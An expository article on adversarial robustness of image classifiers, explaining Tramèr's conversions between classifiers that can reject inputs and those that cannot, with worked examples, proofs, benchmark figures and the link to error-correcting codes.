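# Converting between classifiers that can reject inputs and classifiers that cannot, and what the conversion says about robustness claims

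## Classifiers that can reject, and how their robustness is scored

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for an image. Classifiers that do well on ordinary data can fail badly when somebody deliberately alters the input, even by amounts too small to see. One kind of defence trains the classifier to label the altered input correctly anyway. Another lets the classifier refuse to answer when something about the input seems wrong. For alterations of limited size, these two tasks are nearly equivalent, although refusing sounds easier and many researchers have treated it that way. If computing time does not matter, a classifier that succeeds at either task can be converted into one that succeeds at the other, up to a factor of two in the size of the alteration. Anyone judging a claim about a classifier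 that refuses can therefore compare it with what classifiers that always answer have achieved, but the comparison needs an exact way of counting errors.

### Small changes to an input

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph and added a faint pattern to it, too weak for a viewer to notice. The label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave the picture changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), describes the figure. The recipe for the pattern fits on one line:

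x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and J is the network's training loss, which is large when the network gets the label wrong. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker moves every value by the same amount ε in that direction. In the panda picture, ε was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, which is the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

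Such small steps suffice because their effects add up. A network repeatedly takes weighted sums of its inputs. If n inputs have weights of average size m, an attacker who changes each input by at most ε can shift the sum by up to εmn, which grows with the number of inputs.

An unaltered input from the same source as the training data is a clean input. The perturbation radius, also written ε, is the greatest distance by which the attacker may move it. Distance here needs a definition, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the usual ones. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one: square all the changes, add them, take the root. (A third, L0, counts how many pixels have changed.)

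Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image at once by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. That is the usual radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted it for a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, along with a radius of 0.5 for Euclidean distance. They took both radii from earlier work, which had set them so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the radius. Otherwise, it would be unclear what counts as a wrong answer on an altered image.

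Radii in different metrics are not interchangeable, so a robustness figure means little without its metric and radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean radius of 0.5. But an attacker limited to that Euclidean radius can change a single value by half its range, far more than 8/255.

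As of April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard listed a normally trained network that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0.0% under attack at 8/255. The best defended network reached 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. Across 98 defended models on this task, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found averages of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack. The clean average was 7.59 points below that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Further progress by the same route appears to require far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, reports that training the record holder took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and that, on the fitted trend, reaching the plateau of about 90% would take on the order of 10³⁰.

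### The option to refuse

A rejecting classifier can output "reject" instead of a label, while an ordinary classifier labels every input. Rejecting classifiers are also called selective classifiers or, when they are meant to catch attacks, detectors.

The option to reject is much older than research on adversarial examples. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) worked out when a character-reading machine should decline to answer. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule that the machine should reject whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of that for an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

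Chow's rule needs reliable probabilities, and an attack makes them unreliable. In an experiment on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Given that average, a confidence threshold of 90% would have rejected fewer than a quarter of them.

Detectors therefore tend to look for something other than doubt between labels. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot reliably choose the right label, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. It places adversarial examples under novelty. Researchers hoped that tampering would leave statistical traces that a detector could spot without knowing the right label. Carlini and Wagner write that the field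 turned to detection because attempts to label altered images correctly had failed. They then defeated all ten detectors they studied. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that the leaderboard's standard attack produces at 8/255. But that attack is designed to fool only the classifier, not to evade a detector.

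### Three ways of counting errors

The definitions below follow *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), which proved the near-equivalence. Let x be a clean input with correct label y, f the classifier, and d the chosen metric. Pr is the probability over a random draw of x and y, so the probability of an event is the share of clean inputs for which it holds.

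Error: R(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Robust error: R_ε(f) = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Robust error with rejection: R_ε^rej(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor "reject" for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels. Robust error is the share for which the classifier mislabels at least one point within the radius, since the attacker will choose such a point. Robust error with rejection is the share for which the classifier rejects or mislabels the clean input, or accepts and mislabels some point within the radius. Robust accuracy, with or without rejection, is one minus the corresponding error. For a classifier that cannot reject, robust error and robust error with rejection are equal.

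The table uses a made-up rejecting classifier and five clean images to show how the measures differ. Robust error is defined for ordinary classifiers, so the table counts every rejection as a wrong answer, as *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) also does.

| Image | Answer on the clean image | Answers elsewhere within the radius | Error | Robust error | Robust error with rejection |
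|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | all right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | some right, some "reject" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | right | some "reject", some wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | "reject" | some right, some "reject" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | wrong | some right, some wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The classifier has an error of 40%, a robust error of 80% and a robust error with rejection of 60%. The last two figures differ only because of image 2, which the attacker can make the classifier reject but not mislabel. Image 3 counts as an error under both measures because, although the classifier rejects some of the altered versions, the attacker needs only one that it accepts and mislabels.

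Image 4 counts as an error although the classifier never gives it a wrong label. If rejecting clean inputs did not count as an error, the score would improve to 2 of 5, and a program that rejects everything would make no errors. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a program avoids all errors only by rejecting ordinary inputs too. Under the definition above, it fails on all five images.

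Rejections of altered inputs go unpenalized for a different reason: they deny the attacker the wrong label they wanted. Whether they should go entirely unpenalized is open to dispute. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may not know what to do next, and a human may have to step in. They also test CCAT, a rejecting classifier from 2020. On handwritten digits, it has a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.50% at an L∞ radius of 0.4, and it rejects only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.30% of the test images it rejects some alteration no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the radius. Their remedy is a second, smaller radius, within which a rejection counts as an error. Setting this inner radius to zero gives robust error with rejection, and setting it to ε gives plain robust error. The objection is a good one for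 anyone who means to deploy such a system, since a classifier can score highly while rejecting almost every image an attacker has altered. The near-equivalence, however, concerns the score that never penalizes rejecting altered inputs, which is also the score most favorable to rejecting classifiers.

### Measured and certified robustness

All three measures have exact values, but only the plain error is easy to estimate, by running the classifier on a test set and counting its errors. Robust error depends on every point within the radius, and there are far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

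Researchers usually report the result of an attack, a program that searches near each test image for a point the classifier labels wrongly. An image counts as robust if the search finds none. Because the search can miss such points, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, which may be much lower. The leaderboard's standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones. The best evidence comes from adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence being tested.

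Two leaderboard entries show how a bound can fall without any change to the classifier. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation to the best network of the time and reported a record 75.28% under AutoAttack, up from 73.71%. According to RobustBench, a further attack lowered the figure to 73.10%, below that of the original network. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers reused attack images made for the network it was built on.

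Certified robustness is robustness proved for every point within the radius. One way to get a proof is to build the network so that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Then, if the top label leads by enough on the clean image, no point within the radius can change the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images for which a verifier completes such a proof. This is a lower bound, since the verifier may fail to find a proof for an image that is robust, and the true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the measured one. For one older network on the leaderboard, the two figures are close, at 32.24% certified and 32.64% measured, but that network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

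Elsewhere, certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy measured under attack. BRONet, one of the earlier networks that *LipNeXt* (2026) lists for comparison, has a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 70.6% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 42.5% at 108/255 (about 0.42). At the larger radius of 0.5, the 20 defended models in Bunzel's survey average 76.36% under attack. These are different networks, so the gap does not show how far the measured figures are inflated. Part of the gap arises because designing a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy.

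The same distinction applies to rejecting classifiers. An attack on one has to find an input that the classifier accepts but labels wrongly. If the attack searches poorly for inputs that meet both conditions, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

### What learning costs, and what a reduction is

In learning theory, a method's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. Its running time is how long it takes to train or, once trained, to label an input. A method may need few examples and still take too long to run in practice.

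VC dimension measures how rich a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label points "yes" inside one interval of a line and "no" outside it can label two points in all four ways. None of them can label the outer two of three points "yes" and the middle one "no", so the VC dimension is 2.

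In the usual setting, the learner chooses a classifier before any test input arrives. A transductive learner first receives the whole unlabelled test batch, including any altered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, for example, a filter for offensive images that runs once a day and flags rejected images for inspection.

A reduction is a method for turning any solution of one problem into a solution of another. For example, anyone who can sort a list of numbers, however they do it, can find the median by taking the middle entry of the sorted list. Difficulty carries over in the opposite direction, because if finding medians were infeasible, sorting would be too.

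Tramèr gives two recipes, one for turning a rejecting classifier into an ordinary one and one for the reverse. Both change only how a trained classifier handles inputs, so neither needs more training examples. However, both must search the points near an input (every input when adding the option to reject, only rejected inputs when removing it), and this search is generally too slow to do exactly for a neural network. The recipes are therefore mainly useful for comparing the two kinds of classifier. Ordinary classifiers have a leaderboard and a defence, training on attacked images, that has withstood years of attempts to break it. When Tramèr wrote, rejecting classifiers had no comparable benchmark, so readers had little to compare an impressive detection result with.

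## Turning a classifier that rejects into one that always answers

When a robust classifier rejects an altered image, the clean original is close by. The classifier accepts that original and labels it correctly, so searching near the rejected image can recover the label. Tramèr turned this idea into a theorem. Here, g is the trained classifier that can reject, and f is the ordinary classifier built from it.

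**Theorem.** Let d be any metric. If g has error R(g) = α and robust error with rejection R_ε^rej(g) = β, then there is an explicit ordinary classifier f with R(f) ≤ α and R_{ε/2}(f) ≤ β.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose g rejects or mislabels 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and has a robust error with rejection of 10% at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Then f, which never rejects, mislabels at most 5% of clean images and has a robust error of at most 10% at 4/255, half the original radius.

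### The procedure and the proof

Given an input z, which an attacker may or may not have altered, f works as follows.

1. Run g on z. If g gives a label, output that label.
2. If g rejects z, search for any point within ε/2 of z that g accepts. If there is one, output the label that g gives it.
3. If g rejects every point within ε/2 of z, output a label at random.

The bound on the clean error follows from step 1. f gives the same label as g on any clean input that g labels correctly, so f can be wrong only on the clean inputs that g rejects or mislabels, which make up a share α of all clean inputs.

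For the robust error, the proof shows that whenever f fails on a clean input at radius ε/2, g fails on the same input at radius ε. Let x be a clean input with correct label y, and suppose f gives a wrong label to some z with d(x, z) ≤ ε/2. The proof then considers three cases, one for each step that could have produced the wrong label.

- Step 1 produced it. Then g accepts z and mislabels it. Since z is within ε of x, g is not robust on x.
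- Step 2 produced it. Then g accepts and mislabels some point x′ with d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2. By the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour), d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So x′ is a point within ε of x that g accepts with a wrong label, and g is not robust on x.
- Step 3 produced it. Then g rejects every point within ε/2 of z. The clean input x is one of those points, so g rejects x, which counts as an error.

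In each case x already counts towards β, so f fails on at most a fraction β of clean inputs, which completes the proof.

The third case depends on the rule that rejecting a clean input is an error. Without this rule, g could reject everything and have β = 0, while f guessed every time. The proof treats every guess as a failure, so it does not rely on any guess being correct.

The proof also shows why f should search out to exactly ε/2. Suppose the attacker can move x by up to a, and f searches up to a distance r. Then f needs r ≥ a to be sure of finding at least the clean input x, and a + r ≤ ε to be sure that everything it finds lies within ε of x, where g can be trusted. Both conditions can hold only if a ≤ ε/2, and when a = ε/2, r must also be ε/2.

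The bound β can be higher than the actual robust error of f. On the five made-up images in the table above, g had a robust error with rejection of 3 in 5. At half the radius, f is certainly right on images 1 and 2. It is certainly wrong on image 5, because g mislabels the clean image and f copies that label. On image 4, g rejects the clean image but correctly labels every nearby point it accepts, so f may well give the right answer. On image 3, whether f is right depends on which accepted points the search finds. The robust error of f is therefore between 1 in 5 and 3 in 5.

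### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers and the only clean inputs are 0, with label A, and 10, with label B. The rejecting classifier g answers A from −1 to 1 and B from 9 to 11, and it rejects everything else. An attacker who starts from 0 must reach 9 before g accepts a wrong label, and one who starts from 10 must reach 1. Both distances are 9, so g has zero robust error with rejection at every radius below 9.

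With ε = 8, f searches up to a distance of 4. If an attacker moves the input from 0 to 4, g rejects it and f searches from 0 to 8. In that range, g accepts only the points from 0 to 1, so f correctly answers A. For an input of 4.9, the search runs from 0.9 to 8.9 and still finds only A. For an input of 5, it runs from 1 to 9 and reaches both accepted zones, so f may return either label.

The theorem guarantees correct answers up to a distance of 4, but here f gives them up to just below 5, because the search only has to reach the edge of an accepted zone, not the clean input at its centre. A search of distance r from a rejected input z between the two zones reaches zone A if z ≤ 1 + r and zone B if z ≥ 9 − r. The table gives the results for four choices of ε, with the attacker starting from 0.

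| ε | Search distance | Correct answers guaranteed up to | First possible failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | just above 3 | the search finds nothing and f guesses |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | the search reaches both zones |
| 8.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | the search reaches both zones |
| 10 | 5 | no guarantee | 4 | the search reaches both zones |

In the last row, ε is larger than the radius within which g is robust. The attacker can reach a wrongly accepted point from either clean input, so β is 100% and the theorem gives no guarantee.

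If f copied the label of the nearest accepted point instead of any accepted point, it would fail only at 5 in each of the last three rows. No ordinary classifier can do better on this line, since 5 is equally far from both clean inputs.

### Why the factor of two cannot be improved

If the accepted zones shrink to single points a distance D apart, g accepts only the two clean inputs. An attacker then has to move an input the full distance D to reach an accepted point with the wrong label, so g's robust error with rejection is zero at every radius below D.

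An ordinary classifier has to give the midpoint some label. The midpoint is D/2 from both clean inputs, so an attacker can reach it from either one, and any label is wrong for one of them. If the two clean inputs are equally likely, every ordinary classifier has a robust error of at least 50% at radius D/2, so none does better than always answering A. At any radius below D/2, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer clean input makes no errors.

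Suppose a conversion always kept 60% of the radius. With D = 10, g is robust at ε = 9, so the conversion would have to produce an ordinary classifier that makes no errors at a radius of 5.4. This is impossible because the midpoint is only 5 away from each of the two points, and whatever label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. The same argument rules out any fraction above one half, provided that ε is close enough to D.

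So the option to reject can double the radius, and the theorem shows that it can never do more than that if computing time is ignored. The gain in a given case depends on the data and on g. At the opposite extreme from the two-point example, if g never rejects anything, f always stops at step 1, so the conversion leaves g unchanged and it keeps its whole radius.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

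Engineers have long known the same factor of two from communication over noisy lines. The sender transmits only strings from an agreed list, called codewords. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. A code with just two codewords, 000 and 111, can detect two errors but correct only one. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a string that is not on the list and can tell that something went wrong. If the receiver can assume that at most one bit has flipped, it can also correct the error. For example, 010 is one flip away from 000 and two away from 111, so the sender must have sent 000. But two flips could turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111, and the receiver would correct it to the wrong codeword.

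In general, if a code can detect up to d errors, its codewords must be more than d flips apart. Otherwise d or fewer flips could turn one codeword into another undetected. The receiver can then correct up to d/2 errors, rounded down, by choosing the codeword closest to the received string, which is called minimum-distance decoding. For example, the five-bit strings with an even number of ones form a code that detects one error (d = 1) but corrects none, because 10000 is one flip away from both 00000 and 10001.

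Tramèr describes the conversion as an analogue of this method. Clean inputs correspond to codewords, altered inputs correspond to noisy messages, and any metric can replace the Hamming distance. The two-point example is then a code with two codewords.

Unlike a receiver, which has the list of codewords, f has no list of all clean images, so it relies on g to accept or reject each point. The accepted point f finds may be an image that no camera would ever produce. That does no harm, because when g is robust on x, g correctly labels every point it accepts within ε of x.

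Another difference is that the designer of a code can place the codewords far apart, while the data fixes the distances between classes of images. However g is trained, it can be robust at radius ε on two clean inputs with different labels only if those inputs are more than ε apart, since g accepts both.

### What the search costs

Step 1 takes a single run of g and step 3 takes almost no time, so nearly all the computation is in step 2. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the search covers every image that differs from z by at most four levels in each of its 3,072 colour values. Each value has up to nine options, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ images, far too many to try one by one.

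A practical program would instead follow gradients, as an attacker does, starting at z and taking small steps in whatever direction brings g closer to accepting. This works reliably on convex problems, where any point that no small step can improve is also the best point overall. With neural networks the problem is not convex in general, so the search can get stuck where g rejects everything nearby, even if an accepted point exists elsewhere within reach.

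Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, showed how hard this kind of search can be. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which are standard components that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs stored with a fixed number of bits, as images are, they proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network gives a different output anywhere within a given radius of an input. Their proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so that finding a point with a different output amounts to finding values that make the formula true.

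They were studying attacks on ordinary classifiers, but step 2 has the same form. If we treat "reject" as one more output of the network and start from an input that g rejects, then any point with a different output is one that g accepts. So no method can do the search in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and the proof uses specially constructed networks, so a trained network could be much easier to search.

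Marro and Lombardi also measured how closely inexact methods estimate the distance to the nearest point with a different label. On small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the best result from a pool of seven attacks overestimated the exact distance by an average of between 2.04% and 4.65%. If a search for accepted points were equally accurate, it would miss few points except those near the edge of its range.

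However, there is reason to expect worse results, because those networks were small enough to compute the exact distance and could not reject inputs. A rejecting classifier may accept only a tiny region around each clean input. In the two-point example it accepts a single point, and a search by small steps has nothing to guide it to that point.

All of this extra computation happens when f labels an input. Training is unaffected, so the sample complexity stays the same. If a method needs 50,000 training images to produce a g whose robust error with rejection is β at radius ε, the same 50,000 images are enough to produce an ordinary classifier whose robust error is at most β at radius ε/2.

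Tramèr argues that, for this reason, f is presumably weaker than a classifier whose designers also had unlimited computing power for training. Marro and Lombardi's results show how much harder training can be. Finding weights that make a ReLU network give the same answer everywhere around even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most researchers believe that such problems would remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly. The conversion does not have to solve that problem because it starts from an already trained g.

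Whether a fast conversion exists is an open question. Tramèr considers it implausible, at least for an approach based on minimum-distance decoding. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) give a fast conversion for a different setting, where the attacker may submit any input but both attacker and defender have limited resources. They compare defenders that detect bad inputs with defenders that "mitigate" them by supplying a correct answer, and prove that for classification either kind can be turned into the other without a large increase in training examples or running time. But a mitigating defender in their model may still flag an input as suspicious instead of answering correctly. To turn a detector into a mitigator, they output the original model's answer together with the detector's flag. Their conversion therefore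 avoids the slow part of Tramèr's, which is finding a label for an input that the detector has refused.

### What happens when the search is imperfect

Suppose that f uses a fast search that sometimes misses accepted points. Let x be a clean input on which g is robust at radius ε, and let z be an altered version of x within ε/2 of it. Any accepted point that the search finds within ε/2 of z is within ε of x, so g labels it correctly and f copies that label. So f can mislabel z only if the search finds no accepted point and f has to guess.

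This works only if g accepts every candidate the search reports and each one is close enough to z. Both conditions are easy to check, by running g once on the candidate and measuring its distance to z. Marro and Lombardi describe a similar one-sided guarantee for their own defence, which runs an attack on each input. With an inexact attack, the defence raises no false alarms but can miss inputs it should flag.

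The theorem's bound then needs an extra term:

R_{ε/2}(f) ≤ β + m

Here m is the share of clean inputs on which g is robust but for which the attacker can find a rejected point within ε/2 where the search finds nothing. The search may still mislabel inputs on which g is not robust, but β already includes them.

The size of m depends on the worst point near each input, not on how often the search succeeds. On the line with ε = 8, a crude search might try only the two points at a distance of exactly 4, in place of the full search. From an input of 4, it tries 0 and 8, finds that g accepts 0, and correctly answers A. From an input of 2, it tries −2 and 6, and since g rejects both, f has to guess. This version of f is right from 3 to just below 5 but guesses everywhere between 1 and 3, so an attacker who knows the search will choose a smaller change to the input over a larger one. Similarly,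 a search that succeeds on 99% of altered images chosen at random might still fail on at least one image near almost every clean image, leaving f to guess, and with ten classes a random guess is right only one time in ten.

A practical version of f would therefore need testing against adaptive attacks that target both the search and g. If it answered "reject" whenever the search found nothing, it would give no wrong labels within ε/2 of any input on which g is robust, but it would again be a rejecting classifier.

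### What the proof needs from the distance

The proof assumes nothing about images, neural networks or the distribution of the data. The second case needs the triangle inequality, and the third needs distance to be symmetric, so that x is within ε/2 of z whenever z is within ε/2 of x. Every metric, including the L∞, L2 and L0 distances, has both properties. For example, a classifier that is robust with rejection when an attacker changes any 50 pixels can be converted into an ordinary classifier that is robust to changes in any 25.

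Tramèr points out that adversarial patches are an exception. A patch is a block of neighbouring pixels that the attacker can overwrite freely, like a sticker on a road sign. Its size is usually the number of pixels in the block, which does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the attacker overwrites a 5 × 5 square in one corner of a 32 × 32 image, and the search then changes a 5 × 5 square in the opposite corner. Each change has a size of 25, but the only square that covers both corners is the whole image, with a size of 1,024. The search can thus arrive at an image that differs from the clean one in two separate places, and robustness against single patches does not guarantee how g labels that image.

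The notation in *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) helps show what can replace a metric. U(x) is the set of all inputs that the attacker can make from x. U²(x) is the set the attacker can make by applying two such changes in a row, and U⁻¹(z) is the set of inputs from which the attacker could have made z. U^{1/2} is a smaller kind of change, if one exists, that gives exactly U when applied twice. When U is a ball of radius ε under one of the usual distances, U² is the ball of radius 2ε, U^{1/2} is the ball of radius ε/2, and U⁻¹ is the same as U.

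The proof works for any U that has such a half, provided that the attacker can undo each half-change with another half-change. If g is robust with rejection against U, then f is robust against U^{1/2}. A single patch has no such half, because two smaller patches can land in opposite corners, where one patch can't cover both. Two patches have a half, which is one patch. A classifier that is robust with rejection against any two patches therefore gives an ordinary classifier that is robust against any one patch, but the proof guarantees nothing if the original classifier is only robust against one.

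The condition about undoing changes matters too. If the attacker can only brighten pixels, f has to search among darker versions of z to get back to the clean image. Some of these may be darker than the clean image, and a g that is robust only to brightening might mislabel them.

### Why an explicit construction matters

Proving only that a robust ordinary classifier exists would be a much weaker result. Any two clean inputs on which g is robust at radius ε are more than ε apart if their labels differ, so a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest such input would be right on all of them at radius ε/2. But nobody could build this classifier without knowing all those inputs and their labels. Its existence would also add little to what researchers already assume. As Tramèr notes, they usually presume that robust classification is possible, because human vision appears to be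 robust.

The classifier f, in contrast, needs only the trained g, a value of ε and enough computing time to run a search. A claim that g is robust therefore implies that its training data and method are also enough to produce an ordinary classifier that is robust at half the radius. In the example with invented numbers, the designers of g would already have everything they need for an ordinary classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 90% at 4/255, except the time to run it. How surprising that would be depends on whether a very long search can by itself make a classifier more robust.

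## Turning a classifier that always answers into one that rejects

An attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds by moving the input across a boundary between two labels. If the classifier is robust, the boundary is some way from the clean input, so an attacker with a limited budget can move the input only slightly past it. A classifier that rejects every input near a boundary blocks such attacks, so the attacker has to move the input further. Tramèr turned this idea into a second theorem, the reverse of the first. In this theorem, f is a trained ordinary classifier and g is the rejecting classifier built from it.

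**Theorem.** If f has robust error R_{ε/2}(f) = β, then there is an explicit rejecting classifier g with R(g) ≤ β and R_ε^rej(g) ≤ β.

For example, if f has a robust error of 10% at an L∞ radius of 4/255, then g has a robust error with rejection of at most 10% at 8/255. Tramèr states the theorem for any metric, but the proof relies on a property that some metrics lack.

### The procedure and the proof

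Given an input z, g works as follows.

1. Run f on z and note the label.
2. Search for any point within ε/2 of z to which f gives a different label. If there is one, reject z.
3. Otherwise, output the label from step 1.

The proof shows that if f is robust at radius ε/2 on a clean input x with correct label y, then g makes no error on x.

- On x itself, the search finds only the label y, so g accepts x and labels it correctly.
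- Suppose g accepted some altered version z, within ε of x, with a wrong label w. Since g accepted z, f gives the label w to every point within ε/2 of z. Now take a point m halfway between x and z. It lies within ε/2 of z, so f labels it w. It also lies within ε/2 of x, so f labels it y. Both cannot be true, so g accepts no such z.

So g can fail only on clean inputs where f is not robust at ε/2, and these make up a share β.

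In the earlier example on a line, the clean inputs are 0, with label A, and 10, with label B. Let f answer A below 5 and B from 5 upwards. With ε = 8, g searches up to a distance of 4. From 0.9, the search reaches only 4.9 and finds only A, so g accepts. From 1, it reaches 5 and finds B, so g rejects. Overall, g answers A below 1 and B from 9 upwards, and rejects everything in between. An attacker who starts from 0 has to reach 9 to get a wrong answer from g, but only 5 to get one from f.

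### The price on clean inputs

Unlike the first conversion, this one does not preserve accuracy on clean inputs. The classifier g labels a clean input correctly only if f is robust on it at ε/2. As Tramèr notes, the clean accuracy of g therefore equals the robust accuracy of f.

Robust error with rejection also counts errors on clean inputs, so it cannot be lower than β either. Both errors of g equal β, and an attack on g can succeed only from clean inputs that g already rejects or mislabels.

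The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. If that figure is exact, the conversion gives a classifier with the same robust accuracy with rejection at 16/255. But the converted classifier's accuracy on clean images is also 73.71%, down from 93.68%. It rejects about 20% of all clean images even though the original network labels them correctly.

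On the line, the conversion loses no performance on clean inputs, because f is robust on both of them. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) finds a more general tradeoff in a statistical model of two-class problems. The classifier becomes more robust only by losing some performance on unaltered data, whatever rule it uses to reject inputs.

The conversion takes f as given, and training the classifier together with its option to reject may sacrifice less accuracy on clean images. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) proposed a method that learns both the labels and the region to refuse, with an explicit trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In tests by Chen and colleagues, RCD, another jointly trained classifier, answers about 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a robust accuracy with rejection of 46.70% at 8/255.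 A converted classifier with the same robust accuracy would answer only 46.70% of clean images correctly.

### When there is no halfway point

The proof needs a point m within ε/2 of both x and z, and under some metrics there may be none. Under the Hamming distance, different strings are at least 1 apart, so if ε = 1, the only string within ε/2 of z is z itself. The search then never finds a different label, so g never rejects and is the same as f.

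No other construction would make the theorem true in this case. Suppose the clean inputs are 000, with label A, and 001, with label B, and are equally likely. A classifier f that looks only at the last bit labels both correctly, so its robust error at radius ½ is zero. The theorem would then give a rejecting classifier g with no errors at radius 1. But if g labels both clean inputs correctly, an attacker can flip the last bit of either one and get a wrong label, and if g rejects one of them, that also counts as an error. So any rejecting classifier fails on at least half of the clean inputs.

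The theorem holds for Hamming distance when ε is even. If two strings differ in at most ε positions, undoing half of the differences, rounded down, gives a string within ε/2 of both. For odd ε, f has to withstand (ε + 1)/2 flips. For example, the code with codewords 000 and 111 can correct one flip and detect two. If ε = 3, a radius of ε/2 = 1.5 allows only one flip, so the theorem would imply that the code can detect three, which is impossible because three flips turn one codeword into the other. The same is true of L0 distance, which counts changed pixels.

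For L∞, L2 and any other distance that comes from a norm, the value-by-value average of two images is always a halfway point between them. Chen and colleagues state their version of the theorem only for these distances. The average may contain fractional colour values that an 8-bit file cannot store. A network can still take such an image as input, but the robustness of f and the search must both cover these images.

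This conversion requires that every change of size ε can be split into two changes of size ε/2, whereas the first required the triangle inequality.

### Using a certificate for the check

Step 2 requires checking whether a network's label changes anywhere within a given radius, a problem that Marro and Lombardi proved NP-complete for ReLU networks. But g doesn't need an exact answer, as long as its test rejects every input that has a label change within that radius.

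A certifier is such a test. It tries to prove that f gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of z, and g accepts z only if the proof succeeds. The proof may fail even when all the labels match, so g may reject an input it could have accepted. But g never accepts an input it should have rejected, so the halfway-point argument still holds. The robust accuracy of g with rejection at ε then equals the certified accuracy of f at ε/2.

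The check is cheapest for networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the scores for the labels can change as the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the formula for Euclidean distance:

C(z) = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

No point within C(z) of z can have a different label. So g runs the network once and accepts z if C(z) is at least ε/2.

The lead of the top score means little if L is unknown. In one of the tutorial's examples, a standard network gives a CIFAR-10 image a lead of 10.2, but that lead shrinks to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a bounded Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image, so the rejecting classifier built from that network would accept the image for any ε up to 0.48.

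GloRo builds the check into the network. It adds a "reject" label whose score is the second-highest score plus √2 · L times the required radius. This label has the highest score exactly when the top label's lead is too small for a certificate. Training can then penalize rejecting a clean input like any other wrong answer, so the network learns to avoid it.

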